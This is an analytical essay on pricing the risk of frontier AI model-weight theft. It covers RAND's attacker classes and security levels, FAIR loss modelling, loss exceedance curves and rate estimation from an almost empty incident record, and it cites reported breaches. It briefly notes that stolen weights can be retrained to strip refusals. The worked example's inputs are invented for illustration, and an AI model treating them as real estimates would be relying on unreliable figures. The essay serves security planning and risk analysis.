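# Estimating expected losses from the theft and misuse of frontier AI model weights

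## Model weights, who might steal them, and why anyone would price the risk

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Once training ends, a model like those behind today's chatbots and coding agents is a very large file of these numbers. To estimate the expected loss from their theft, an analyst must work out how often someone will obtain a copy without permission, how much harm will follow and who will bear it, and then express the result in money per year. No published risk model completes this calculation for AI weights. Its parts exist in older fields that estimate the cost of rare or deliberate harm, chiefly information-risk analysis, catastrophe insurance, terrorism-risk research and security economics.

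Much of the vocabulary comes from one study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the study, which covers frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

### What a thief gets

Weights are expensive to make but cheap to use. To make them, a developer needs thousands of years of processor time (spread over many processors at once), huge amounts of text and other data, and the techniques its researchers have accumulated. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, said such costs were still rising rapidly. A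 thief avoids these costs but needs computing power to run the model, which the RAND team priced in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words, and knowledge of its architecture, the fixed structure into which the weights fit. Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

A developer whose model weights are stolen still has its file but loses control over who else has a copy, so "theft" is a slightly misleading word. The developer can correct, restrict or switch off a model on its own servers, but not a copy on someone else's, which the holder can duplicate as often as they like. An arrest or a court order may recover one disk but doesn't establish how many other copies exist. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and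 refers to press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

A developer's safeguards don't reliably protect a model after its weights are stolen. Some safeguards are separate from the weights. Companies run programs called classifiers that inspect requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and they keep logs and close abusive accounts. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 ships with broader blocking classifiers while Mythos 5 remains available by invitation only. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too. Other safeguards are part of the weights, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. But whoever holds the weights can train the model further, and a modest amount of training on examples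 of compliance can erode the refusals. RAND concludes that once an attacker has the weights, abuse of the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

### Where weight theft begins and ends

For counting losses, weight theft means the unauthorised acquisition of a usable copy of the weights, so an encrypted file without its key would not count. Four other kinds of event are often grouped with weight theft in news coverage, and including them would distort estimates of both its frequency and its cost.

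A developer may publish its weights deliberately. Misuse could then cause as much harm as it would after a theft, but there is no break-in probability to estimate, and better security would not reduce the harm. RAND leaves published models out of its study because securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

Distillation is harder to separate from weight theft. A rival sends many questions to a model through its public interface and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting model imitates the original but has different weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying its models. Because the accusation is of imitation, it does not add to a count of thefts. RAND uses a wider scope that includes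 "mimicry", and its list of 38 routes of attack includes both distillation and model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the actual parameters from the model's responses. A successful extraction would yield a usable copy, so an estimate of theft based on RAND's list should include extraction but not distillation.

Then there are the ideas. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend the earlier RAND framework to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Stolen weights, they argue, give a thief a capability he can deploy at once, while a stolen idea helps him build models of his own, generation after generation, provided that he has the processors, data and engineers to act on it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements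 of its answers. A spy who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model he trained afterwards. The two kinds of theft also happen differently, since an idea can leak in a conversation and terabytes of weights cannot. When an intruder got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum, an episode that the New York Times made public in 2024 and SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* relays, staff discussions of the technology were exposed, but the intruder obtained no credentials for the company's other systems. That was a theft of ideas at most. (The overlap runs one way: stolen weights can reveal some of the ideas that went into them.)

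Most of the misuse that developers report involves no theft of weights. Criminals and state agencies use the model through its normal interface, with accounts they have opened or taken over. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company was able to disrupt the activity in each case because the model was running on infrastructure where it could see the requests and cut them off. Even serious unauthorised access can fall short of weight theft. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the key gave access for roughly two weeks to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that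 block biological requests. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could not have done so if the contractors had copied the weights.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

The likelihood of a theft depends first on who is attempting it. RAND sorts attackers into classes by operational capacity (OC) and matches each class with a security level (SL) meant to stop it. The figures below are approximate upper limits for a single operation.

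| Class | Typical attackers | People | Duration | Budget up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies; also insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
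| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

OC3 is unusual because it groups criminal syndicates with insiders, such as a senior researcher with a grievance, who have far less money and skill but already have access that a syndicate would need to gain. RAND puts them together because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the necessary measures only partly overlap.

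As RAND notes, a state that already has the tools, implants and trained staff pays much less for another operation than it would cost to build everything from nothing, so the budgets do not show what each operation costs such a state. RAND also estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. These figures cover operations against all targets, and the scale does not measure how many are aimed at AI developers.

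The head counts may also be out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the 2024 definitions unchanged, but two months later Anthropic wrote that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers. Anthropic selected the cases it describes, so "collapsed" may overstate the change. But if the claim is even partly right, a team with an OC2 budget can now attempt some of what used to need OC3 staff.

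The security levels are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and standard commercial cloud protections. SL2 keeps the weights on servers, not employees' laptops, but is not meant to stop insiders. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and a restricted software interface that lets staff work with the weights but not easily copy them. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, including physical limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when they are in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for facilities that would meet it.

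The security levels are defined vaguely, which matters for any calculation. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker (at SL4, most of that class's standard operations), but RAND gives no percentage for "likely". The wording for SL5 is weaker, saying only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its class. The experts also agreed much more about the lower levels than the upper ones. RAND records views ranging from the claim that SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

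Experts in the study scored how feasible each route of attack is for each class of attacker, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). Finding and exploiting a software flaw that nobody else knows about scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for OC3 and 5 for both classes of state operation. Bribery scores 1 for the two lowest classes and 4 for OC3. But RAND assumes that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, scores the most capable actor in each class, and counts as a success any step that directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. The scores are therefore not the probability that a theft from a frontier developer succeeds.

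### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its account published by Daily Sabah. RAND says that judging which level a real system meets is challenging and even controversial, so an anonymous placement would be weak evidence on its own.

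Some evidence suggests that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is fully at SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, said so on the record to the Financial Times. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, also reports that Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic added that it was investing in stronger safeguards and believed that no leading developer had yet reached the required level. The concession about insiders is relevant because they belong to OC3, and SL3 is supposed to stop them. ai.rud.is notes that, according to the same risk report, offline monitoring does not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

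Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the task needs continued cooperation between companies and governments. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI replied that the security of its models is among its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, some of which rely on AI. Neither company disputed the placement in the replies the press reported. The evidence as a whole supports a working assumption that the leading developers can stop most criminals, remain somewhat vulnerable to insiders, and cannot count on stopping a capable state.

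### Who would use a number

Knowing that a developer is at SL3 is not enough to decide whether it should pay for SL4. RAND states that its levels do not imply how much security is required, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave organisations to compare the costs and benefits themselves. That comparison needs an estimate of loss, which usually begins with an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If a warehouse has a 1 in 50 chance of burning down in a given year and would cost $5 million to replace, the expected loss is $100,000 a year.

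The $100,000 is an average, because an owner pays nothing in most years and $5 million in one terrible year. How much this matters depends on who is using the estimate.

A developer's chief of security has a limited budget and wants to know which controls reduce expected loss the most per dollar. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three can still be useful for this, as long as the error affects all the controls alike and doesn't change their ranking. Expected loss is less useful to the board, whose members need to know whether the company would survive a theft and decide how large a chance of ruin to accept on the owners' behalf.

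The size of the estimate matters a great deal to an insurer because its premiums must cover both the average loss and the cost of the capital it holds against bad years. Unlike any single client, the insurer must also consider whether one flaw in widely used software could produce claims from several developers at once.

All three need to count only the losses that fall on the developer or its insurer, but a regulator is concerned with harm to people who have no contract with the company and will not be paid under its policy. The regulator has to decide how much protection the public needs beyond what the developer would buy for itself. A RAND study of how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors lists proportionality among the principles that should guide a similar regime for AI developers. A regulator can hardly judge what is proportionate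 without at least a rough estimate of the harm.

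## How frequency and magnitude become a distribution of annual loss

The warehouse calculation, which turned a 1 in 50 chance of a $5 million fire into $100,000 a year, is an example of annualised loss expectancy, an older but still common way to price a security risk. The analyst multiplies the cost of one incident (the single loss expectancy) by the average number of incidents per year (the annual rate of occurrence). Analysts often calculate the cost of one incident by multiplying the asset's value by an exposure factor, the share of that value an incident destroys.

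The exposure factor makes little sense for model weights, because stealing them doesn't destroy them. A larger problem is that the method produces only one number. A shop that loses $1,000 of stock to thieves a hundred times a year has the same annualised loss expectancy as the warehouse, but the shopkeeper can treat the thefts as a running cost, while a single fire could bankrupt the warehouse owner.

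### The branches of FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating the frequency and size of losses as ranges and then combining them. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, defines the method in two 2021 documents. *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* covers the factors, and *Risk Analysis (O-RA)* covers the calculation.

The frequency branch starts from loss event frequency, which here means successful thefts per year. It is the product of threat event frequency (serious attempts per year) and susceptibility (the probability that an attempt succeeds). Threat event frequency in turn depends on how often attackers come into contact with the asset and how likely they are to then act. For weights, contact might mean having a foothold on a network that leads to the storage servers, or knowing an employee who can read the weights. According to The Open Group, whether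 attackers act depends on how valuable the asset looks to them, how much effort they expect to spend, and how they judge the risk of getting caught. Analysts with better evidence about attempts than about contacts can estimate attempts directly.

Susceptibility depends on the attacker's capability and the strength of the defence. FAIR measures both as percentiles of the attacker population, so controls that would stop 80% of attackers have a resistance strength at the 80th percentile. The analyst sets a range for resistance strength and another for the capability of the attackers under study, then draws a value from each thousands of times. Susceptibility is the share of draws in which capability exceeds resistance. Controls at the 80th percentile will usually fail if most of the attackers are near the 90th. RAND's attacker classes do not provide these percentiles, since they rank attackers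 without measuring the distances between them, and The Open Group warns against doing arithmetic with ranks.

(Many FAIR texts call susceptibility "vulnerability". Elsewhere in security that word means a flaw in software or hardware, as the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology* explains.)

The other branch is loss magnitude. A primary loss follows directly from the theft, such as the cost of investigating it. A secondary loss arises when outsiders react, for example when customers leave or a regulator imposes a fine. Outsiders don't always react, so the analyst estimates the probability of a secondary loss as well as its size. The average loss from one event is then:

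average primary loss + (probability of secondary loss × average secondary loss)

The Open Group sorts losses into six forms: productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, competitive advantage, and reputation. All six are losses to a single party, the "primary stakeholder", here the developer. If criminals use a stolen model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners' losses enter the calculation only if they cost the developer something, for instance through a lawsuit. Loss magnitude in FAIR is therefore private loss. To estimate external loss, an analyst has to repeat the calculation with the public as the party that bears the loss.

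### A worked example with invented inputs

The following example shows how the factors combine. Its inputs are inventions for illustration, not estimates for any real developer. Suppose that three of RAND's classes try to steal one frontier model:

| Class (illustration only) | Attempts per year | Success rate | Thefts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3: criminal syndicates, insiders | 4 | 1% | 0.04 |
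| OC4: standard state operations | 2 | 5% | 0.10 |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Total | 6.2 | | 0.24 |

The rates in the table are invented, and real ones would have to come from thin incident records and expert judgement. Even so, the table shows why the number of attempts can be a poor guide to the number of thefts. OC3 attackers make about two-thirds of the attempts but commit only 17% of the thefts, while OC5 operations account for 3% of the attempts and 42% of the thefts. The OC5 row is close to what The Open Group calls an "unstable" risk, in which losses are rare only because few attackers try. Doubling the number of OC5 operations would double the number that succeed.

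For the developer's private loss from one theft, the example uses a 90% range of $0.2 billion to $5 billion, which a real analysis would have to defend. The analyst sees a 1 in 20 chance of a smaller loss and a 1 in 20 chance of a larger one. The Open Group recommends testing such a range by imagining a choice between two bets that each pay $1,000. The first pays if the true figure falls inside the range, and the second pays if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

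The example assumes that losses follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Such losses are never negative, most are moderate, and a few are very large. The median is $1 billion, the square root of 0.2 × 5. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln(5 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (2 × 1.645), or about 0.98. The mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), or about $1.6 billion. It is higher than the median because the rare large losses raise the average.

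### Why the first theft matters most

The standard way to get from single events to a year's total is a compound sum:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the random number of loss events in the year, each X is the random size of one loss, and S is the total loss. Analysts often draw N from a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the number of events is independent of their sizes, the mean of S is the mean of N times the mean of X. In the example that is 0.24 × $1.61 billion, or about $0.39 billion, which is also the annualised loss expectancy. The compound sum also gives the probabilities of different outcomes, which here are a 79% chance of no theft, 19% of exactly one, and about 2.5% of two or more.

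This model is poor for the secrecy of one set of weights, though it is good for stolen laptops, where the tenth costs about as much to replace as the first. The developer can lose the weights' secrecy only once, so adding another $1.6 billion for each later theft counts much of the same loss again. The Open Group notes that a stolen trade secret is lost immediately, although the damage may take a long time to appear or may never appear. In its standard, the group calls for estimating the probability within a stated period for any event that can happen only once.

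A better model for weights therefore uses the time until the first theft. If thefts occur at a steady rate of λ per year, the probability of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). With λ at 0.24, the probability is 21% within one year, 51% within three and 70% within five, and the median wait is 2.9 years. The loss for one year has a 79% chance of being zero and is otherwise a single draw from the lognormal distribution. The mean loss for the year is 0.213 × $1.61 billion, or about $0.34 billion.

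Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues (2022) offer a similar choice in *MAGIC*, a method for deriving the probability of cyber incidents from security questionnaires. In one version, the organisation doesn't promptly notice that attackers have succeeded, changes nothing, and may suffer any number of incidents. In the other, which they consider more realistic, it notices at once and improves its defences, so they stop counting at the first success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the attempt-by-attempt counterpart of the formula above. With model weights, there is a further reason to stop counting at the first theft, because the weights are no longer secret after it.

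Whether the estimate counts only the first theft or every theft makes little difference in a single year, because two thefts in the same year are very unlikely. It makes more difference over several years. If the developer guards the same model for three years, the expected loss in the example is $0.83 billion when only the first theft counts and $1.16 billion when every theft counts in full.

Counting only the first theft leaves out the damage that later thefts can do. If an intelligence agency steals the weights and keeps them to itself, a criminal group that later steals and publishes them does new damage. Each new model the developer trains can also be stolen. As long as later thefts add something, but less on average than a first theft, the true mean loss for one year lies between $0.34 billion and $0.39 billion.

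### Simulating the year and reading the curve

Formulas are enough for an example this simple. They soon become unmanageable when an analyst adds uncertain inputs or several kinds of loss, and the usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer plays out the same year many times with different random draws. For the worked example, the steps are:

1. For each class of attacker, draw the number of attempts from a Poisson distribution with that class's yearly average.
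2. For each attempt, draw a number between 0 and 1. The attempt succeeds if the number is below the class's success rate.
3. If every attempt fails, record a loss of zero. If at least one succeeds, draw one loss from the lognormal distribution and record it. (To simulate repeated losses, draw one loss per success and add them up.)
4. Repeat the first three steps for many thousands of simulated years.
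5. Sort the recorded losses, then read off the mean, the percentiles and the share of years above any given amount.

In one simulated year, five OC3 attempts and one OC4 attempt might fail before a second OC4 attempt succeeds because its random number, 0.03, is below the threshold of 0.05. If the loss drawn for that theft is at the 70th percentile, the computer records a loss of $1.7 billion. The number of simulated years matters most for estimates of extreme losses. With 1,000 years, only ten lie beyond the 99th percentile, so a few unusual draws can noticeably change the estimate of that percentile.

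Analysts usually plot the sorted results as a loss exceedance curve. The horizontal axis is an amount of money, and the vertical axis is the probability that the year's loss will be greater. A board that knows the company could not survive a $5 billion loss finds $5 billion on the horizontal axis, goes up to the curve and reads off the probability. An insurer might start on the vertical axis, at 1% for example, and read off the amount. These are some points on the curve for the worked example, counting only the first theft:

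| Annual private loss greater than (illustration only) | Probability in a year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 21% | 5 years |
| $1 billion | 11% | 9 years |
| $2 billion | 5% | 20 years |
| $5 billion | 1.1% | 90 years |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 500 years |

The curve starts at 21%, not 100%, because most years have no losses. For the same reason, the median annual loss is zero, even though the mean is $0.34 billion.

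Value at risk is the annual loss that has a small stated probability of being exceeded. At a probability of 1%, it is the 99th percentile of annual loss, about $5.2 billion in the example (or about $5.8 billion if every theft counted in full). It doesn't measure how far losses exceed that threshold in the worst years. Tail value at risk reflects this because it is the average loss across those years, about $8.4 billion for the worst 1% in the example. The gap between the two measures could be much wider if the loss distribution had a heavier tail.

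### FAIR-style models of AI systems

Researchers have built FAIR-style models for AI systems, though not for the theft of frontier weights. Their simulation methods would mostly work for weight theft too, but their ways of summarising the results would not, because they suit losses that happen every year.

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, models criminals who tamper with the data behind an AI system that ranks people, so that it favours men. His illustrative inputs include 1 to 10 attempts a year (most likely 5), $1,000 to $8,000 in lost productivity per incident, and legal penalties of $4,000 to $14,000, with a most likely probability of 80%. A simulation of 1,000 years gives a mean annual loss of $55,884, with 10th and 90th percentiles of $30,743 and $87,879. He sets the attackers' capability so far above the defence that nearly every attempt succeeds,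 and about 5.2 attempts a year at roughly $10,800 each come to $56,000, close to the simulated mean.

Enríquez then calculates an "AI value at risk". He sets aside the lowest and highest tenths of the simulated years and takes the 95th percentile of the rest, which is $81,589. That is only the 86th percentile of all the simulated years, so his worst-case figure is below the 90th percentile he has already reported. The error is modest when losses are frequent and similar in size. In the weight-theft example, the same procedure would discard every year with a loss above about $1.1 billion and produce a value at risk of about $0.7 billion, when the true 95th percentile is $2.0 billion.

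*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that helps developers find threats to their AI systems and estimate what they would cost. The user draws the system's architecture, and the tool lists known attacks on each part. Experts then give ranges for the number of incidents and the cost of each, and the tool simulates 100,000 outcomes with Poisson counts and lognormal losses. This is essentially the compound sum, but the display labels the 50th percentile "expected loss", when the expected loss is the mean. With the worked example's inputs, the "expected loss" would be zero, and the "pessimistic" figure, the 80th percentile, would be about $0.2 billion, which is still less than the mean.

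Huwyler's *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) lists model theft under threats to intellectual property. The taxonomy is designed to provide inputs for Monte Carlo models, but it gives no loss figures for model theft. Huwyler suggests that organisations might set their financial reserves at the 95% value at risk, which would be $2.0 billion for the developer in the example. If better security cut the yearly chance of theft from 21% to 4%, the 95% value at risk would fall to zero, because more than 95% of years would have no loss. The company would then hold no reserve against a theft that would still cost $1.6 billion on average. A reserve rule for rare events needs to use a much higher percentile or the tail value at risk.

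### Hidden thefts and different thieves

In FAIR, the Open Group treats an intrusion as a threat event until someone detects it, and only then as a loss event. This works for the developer's own accounts, since customers and regulators can't react to a theft that nobody knows about. But a state that copies the weights unnoticed can use the model from the first day, and other people may suffer the consequences, so an estimate of external loss has to count thefts from the moment of copying. The worked example does this, so its range for private loss has to cover both hidden thefts that cost the developer very little and public ones that cost it a great deal.

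The Open Group also assumes that the risk factors are independent. In the worked example, this means that a theft by a syndicate and a theft by an intelligence agency have the same distribution of losses. In practice, a syndicate might demand a ransom or sell copies, while an agency might say nothing and pass the model to a domestic competitor. The Open Group advises analysts to build separate scenarios when groups of attackers differ greatly in capability, method or frequency, which would give each group its own loss range.

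Under the first-theft model, the analyst can't add up the results of these scenarios, because only one class can be first. The chance that a given class commits the first theft is its share of the total rate, which in the example is 17% for OC3 and 42% each for OC4 and OC5. The combined loss distribution mixes the three classes' loss distributions in those proportions. If better defences stopped all OC3 attackers, thefts would become less frequent, but the average loss per theft could rise or fall, depending on whether OC3 thefts do less or more damage than the others.

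### Randomness and ignorance

Even someone who knew every input exactly could not predict whether a theft would happen this year. Statisticians call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty. Nobody knows the inputs exactly, which adds epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of knowledge. Research can reduce epistemic uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how easily a developer's defences fail, but it cannot remove the randomness in a single year's outcome.

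The worked example has so far treated 0.24 thefts a year as a known rate. If the analyst instead thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.44, the average is still 0.24.

| Thefts per year (illustration only) | Chance of a theft this year | Mean annual loss | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.24 | 21% | $0.34 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Known to be 0.04 | 4% | $0.06 billion | $1.9 billion |
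| Known to be 0.44 | 36% | $0.57 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Either 0.04 or 0.44, even odds | 20% | $0.32 billion | $5.0 billion |

The top and bottom rows are nearly the same, so the final distribution alone does not show whether an analyst knows the rate or is unsure of it by a factor of eleven. But the two analysts should act differently. The uncertain one has good reason to pay for a realistic test of the defences before spending heavily on them, because the result could move the expected loss to $0.06 billion or $0.57 billion. A single figure of $0.34 billion does not show this uncertainty about the rate. It also does not show the randomness of annual losses, since no year in the example is likely to produce a loss close to that amount.

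Disagreements this large do occur. Battaglioni and colleagues estimated the yearly probability that malicious insiders would cause an incident at an imaginary healthcare organisation. Their method gave 97%, a calculation based on a standard scoring system for software flaws gave 15%, and a team of outside experts gave 55%. When analysts disagree about an input and can't resolve it by checking their assumptions, The Open Group recommends running the analysis with each value to see how much the result changes.

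A more thorough simulation runs in two loops. The outer loop draws one set of inputs from the ranges the analyst considers plausible. The inner loop simulates thousands of years with those inputs and produces one exceedance curve. After many passes through the outer loop, the analyst has a band of curves, whose width reflects uncertainty about the inputs, while the slope of each curve reflects random variation from year to year. In the two-rate version of the example, the probability of losing more than $5 billion in a year would range from 0.2% to 1.8%, so a board could see that its chance of a ruinous year depends heavily on something the company does not yet know.

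## Estimating how often theft happens when almost no cases are known

The worked example's rate of 0.24 thefts a year came from invented numbers of attempts and success rates. To estimate a real rate, an analyst would normally start by counting past thefts, but there may not be any. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Whether that finding holds depends on how one classifies three earlier leaks.

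### Leaks, break-ins and near misses

In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image generation, and an archive containing its image models soon circulated online. NovelAI confirmed the intrusion. This was weight theft by any ordinary definition, but the models were hardly frontier models, because NovelAI had made them by further training Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download.

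Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model both leaked after their developers had shared copies outside their own systems. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The Mistral model appeared online in January 2024, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. People who downloaded either model still acquired it without permission.

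The report's finding therefore holds for frontier weights that a developer was keeping private, but not for AI weights in general. An analyst can base an estimate on either definition by applying it consistently. Counting NovelAI's loss without also counting all the years in which other small AI companies lost no weights would make the estimated rate far too high.

The closest case to a theft of frontier weights since December 2025 involves Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials, but it first reported no evidence of access to models or training data, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). On 24 October intruders got in again, through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Fireworks then acknowledged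 that the intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, as 林 (2026) reports in *警惕AI資安風險*. Инк also lists weights among the compromised data, whereas Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions only "datasets and other AI-related data". Incomplete weights are not a usable copy, and Fireworks is not a frontier developer, so the count of frontier thefts stays at zero. The route was not surprising, because researchers at the security firm Wiz had already reached customers' confidential models on three other platforms, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024).

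Outsiders have also broken into the systems of leading developers. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code in under 72 hours, after spending less than $3,000 on AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). In October the startup Cathedral used AI agents to try to break into Anthropic's systems, after its human researchers had tried for a few days and failed. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software in less than 12 hours and reached salary data, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic said that the agents did not reach source code or weights. OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that the code repository Hacktron entered does not contain weights.

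An insider case had come to light earlier in October. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and prosecutors charged him with planting an audio recorder in a conference room. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights.

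None of the three incidents is known to have involved an attempt to take weights, so they didn't test the protections around the models, and Infobae goes too far in concluding that those strong protections stopped all three. Cathedral and Hacktron were demonstrating a break-in and reporting it to the company, and a recorder in a meeting room picks up conversations, not terabytes of weights. The cases are better evidence about how easily an attacker gains a foothold than about how often an attempt to steal the weights fails.

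### What zero thefts can show

A record with no thefts still limits how high the rate can plausibly be. Suppose that frontier developers have together guarded their models for 20 developer-years, for example five companies for four years each. (The figure is an assumption for the worked example.) If thefts happen at a steady rate of λ per developer per year, the probability of seeing none in T developer-years is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

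λ = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. When T is 20, the 95% upper bound is 0.15 thefts a year, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no thefts would be below 5%. The example's rate of 0.24 is above this bound. At that rate, we would expect 4.8 thefts in 20 developer-years, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.8%.

Using 0.15 as the estimate would be a mistake, because it is only an upper bound and doesn't show which of the lower rates is right. A true rate of 0.01 would fit the record very well.

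The calculation also assumes that every theft becomes public. If only a share d does, the record covers the equivalent of d × T developer-years, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (d × T). If 30% of thefts are detected and disclosed, the bound rises to 0.5 a year. The example's rate of 0.24 a year would then be consistent with the record, since it would leave the public record empty 24% of the time. How strongly the empty record counts against that rate therefore depends on d, about which there is little direct evidence.

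A Bayesian calculation replaces the bound with a full range of plausible rates, but the analyst has to say what they believed before seeing the record. A convenient choice for this prior belief is a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. It behaves as if the analyst had already seen a thefts in b developer-years. After k public thefts, the mean estimate is

(a + k) ÷ (b + d × T)

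Suppose two analysts both start with a mean estimate of 0.5 thefts per developer-year. One is only as confident as if they had seen one theft in two developer-years, while the other is as confident as if they had seen four thefts in eight.

| Thefts per developer per year (illustration only) | Every theft becomes public | 30% become public |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three, 95% upper bound | 0.15 | 0.50 |
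| Loose prior: mean | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Loose prior: 95th percentile | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Firm prior: mean | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Firm prior: 95th percentile | 0.28 | 0.55 |

With 30% disclosure, the example's 0.24 falls between the two means. Both analysts started with the same average and saw the same empty record, but one ends up with more than twice the other's rate, and so roughly twice the expected loss. Readers can't see this from the final figure alone, so a report needs to give the prior next to it.

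### Thefts that stay hidden

A theft becomes public only if the developer notices it and someone discloses it. Both steps have failed in similar cases.

HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* describes an indictment alleging that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded confidential files about the company's AI data centres to his own account from May 2022 to May 2023. Google noticed only when he moved more files while he was in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. fZone's *Hack vývojářů z OpenAI vyvolává mnohé obavy*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about a 2023 break-in to the company's internal forum, but did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual. The public found out more than a year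 later.

The most pessimistic view comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey, the head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse. He argues that most attacks by states go undetected. His evidence is that most names on leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency never appear in public reports of intrusions. He expected that weight theft had already happened. The comparison supports a low d but can't supply a value, because a target list includes organisations that an agency never attacked or failed to enter, and victims who discover a spy often keep quiet about it.

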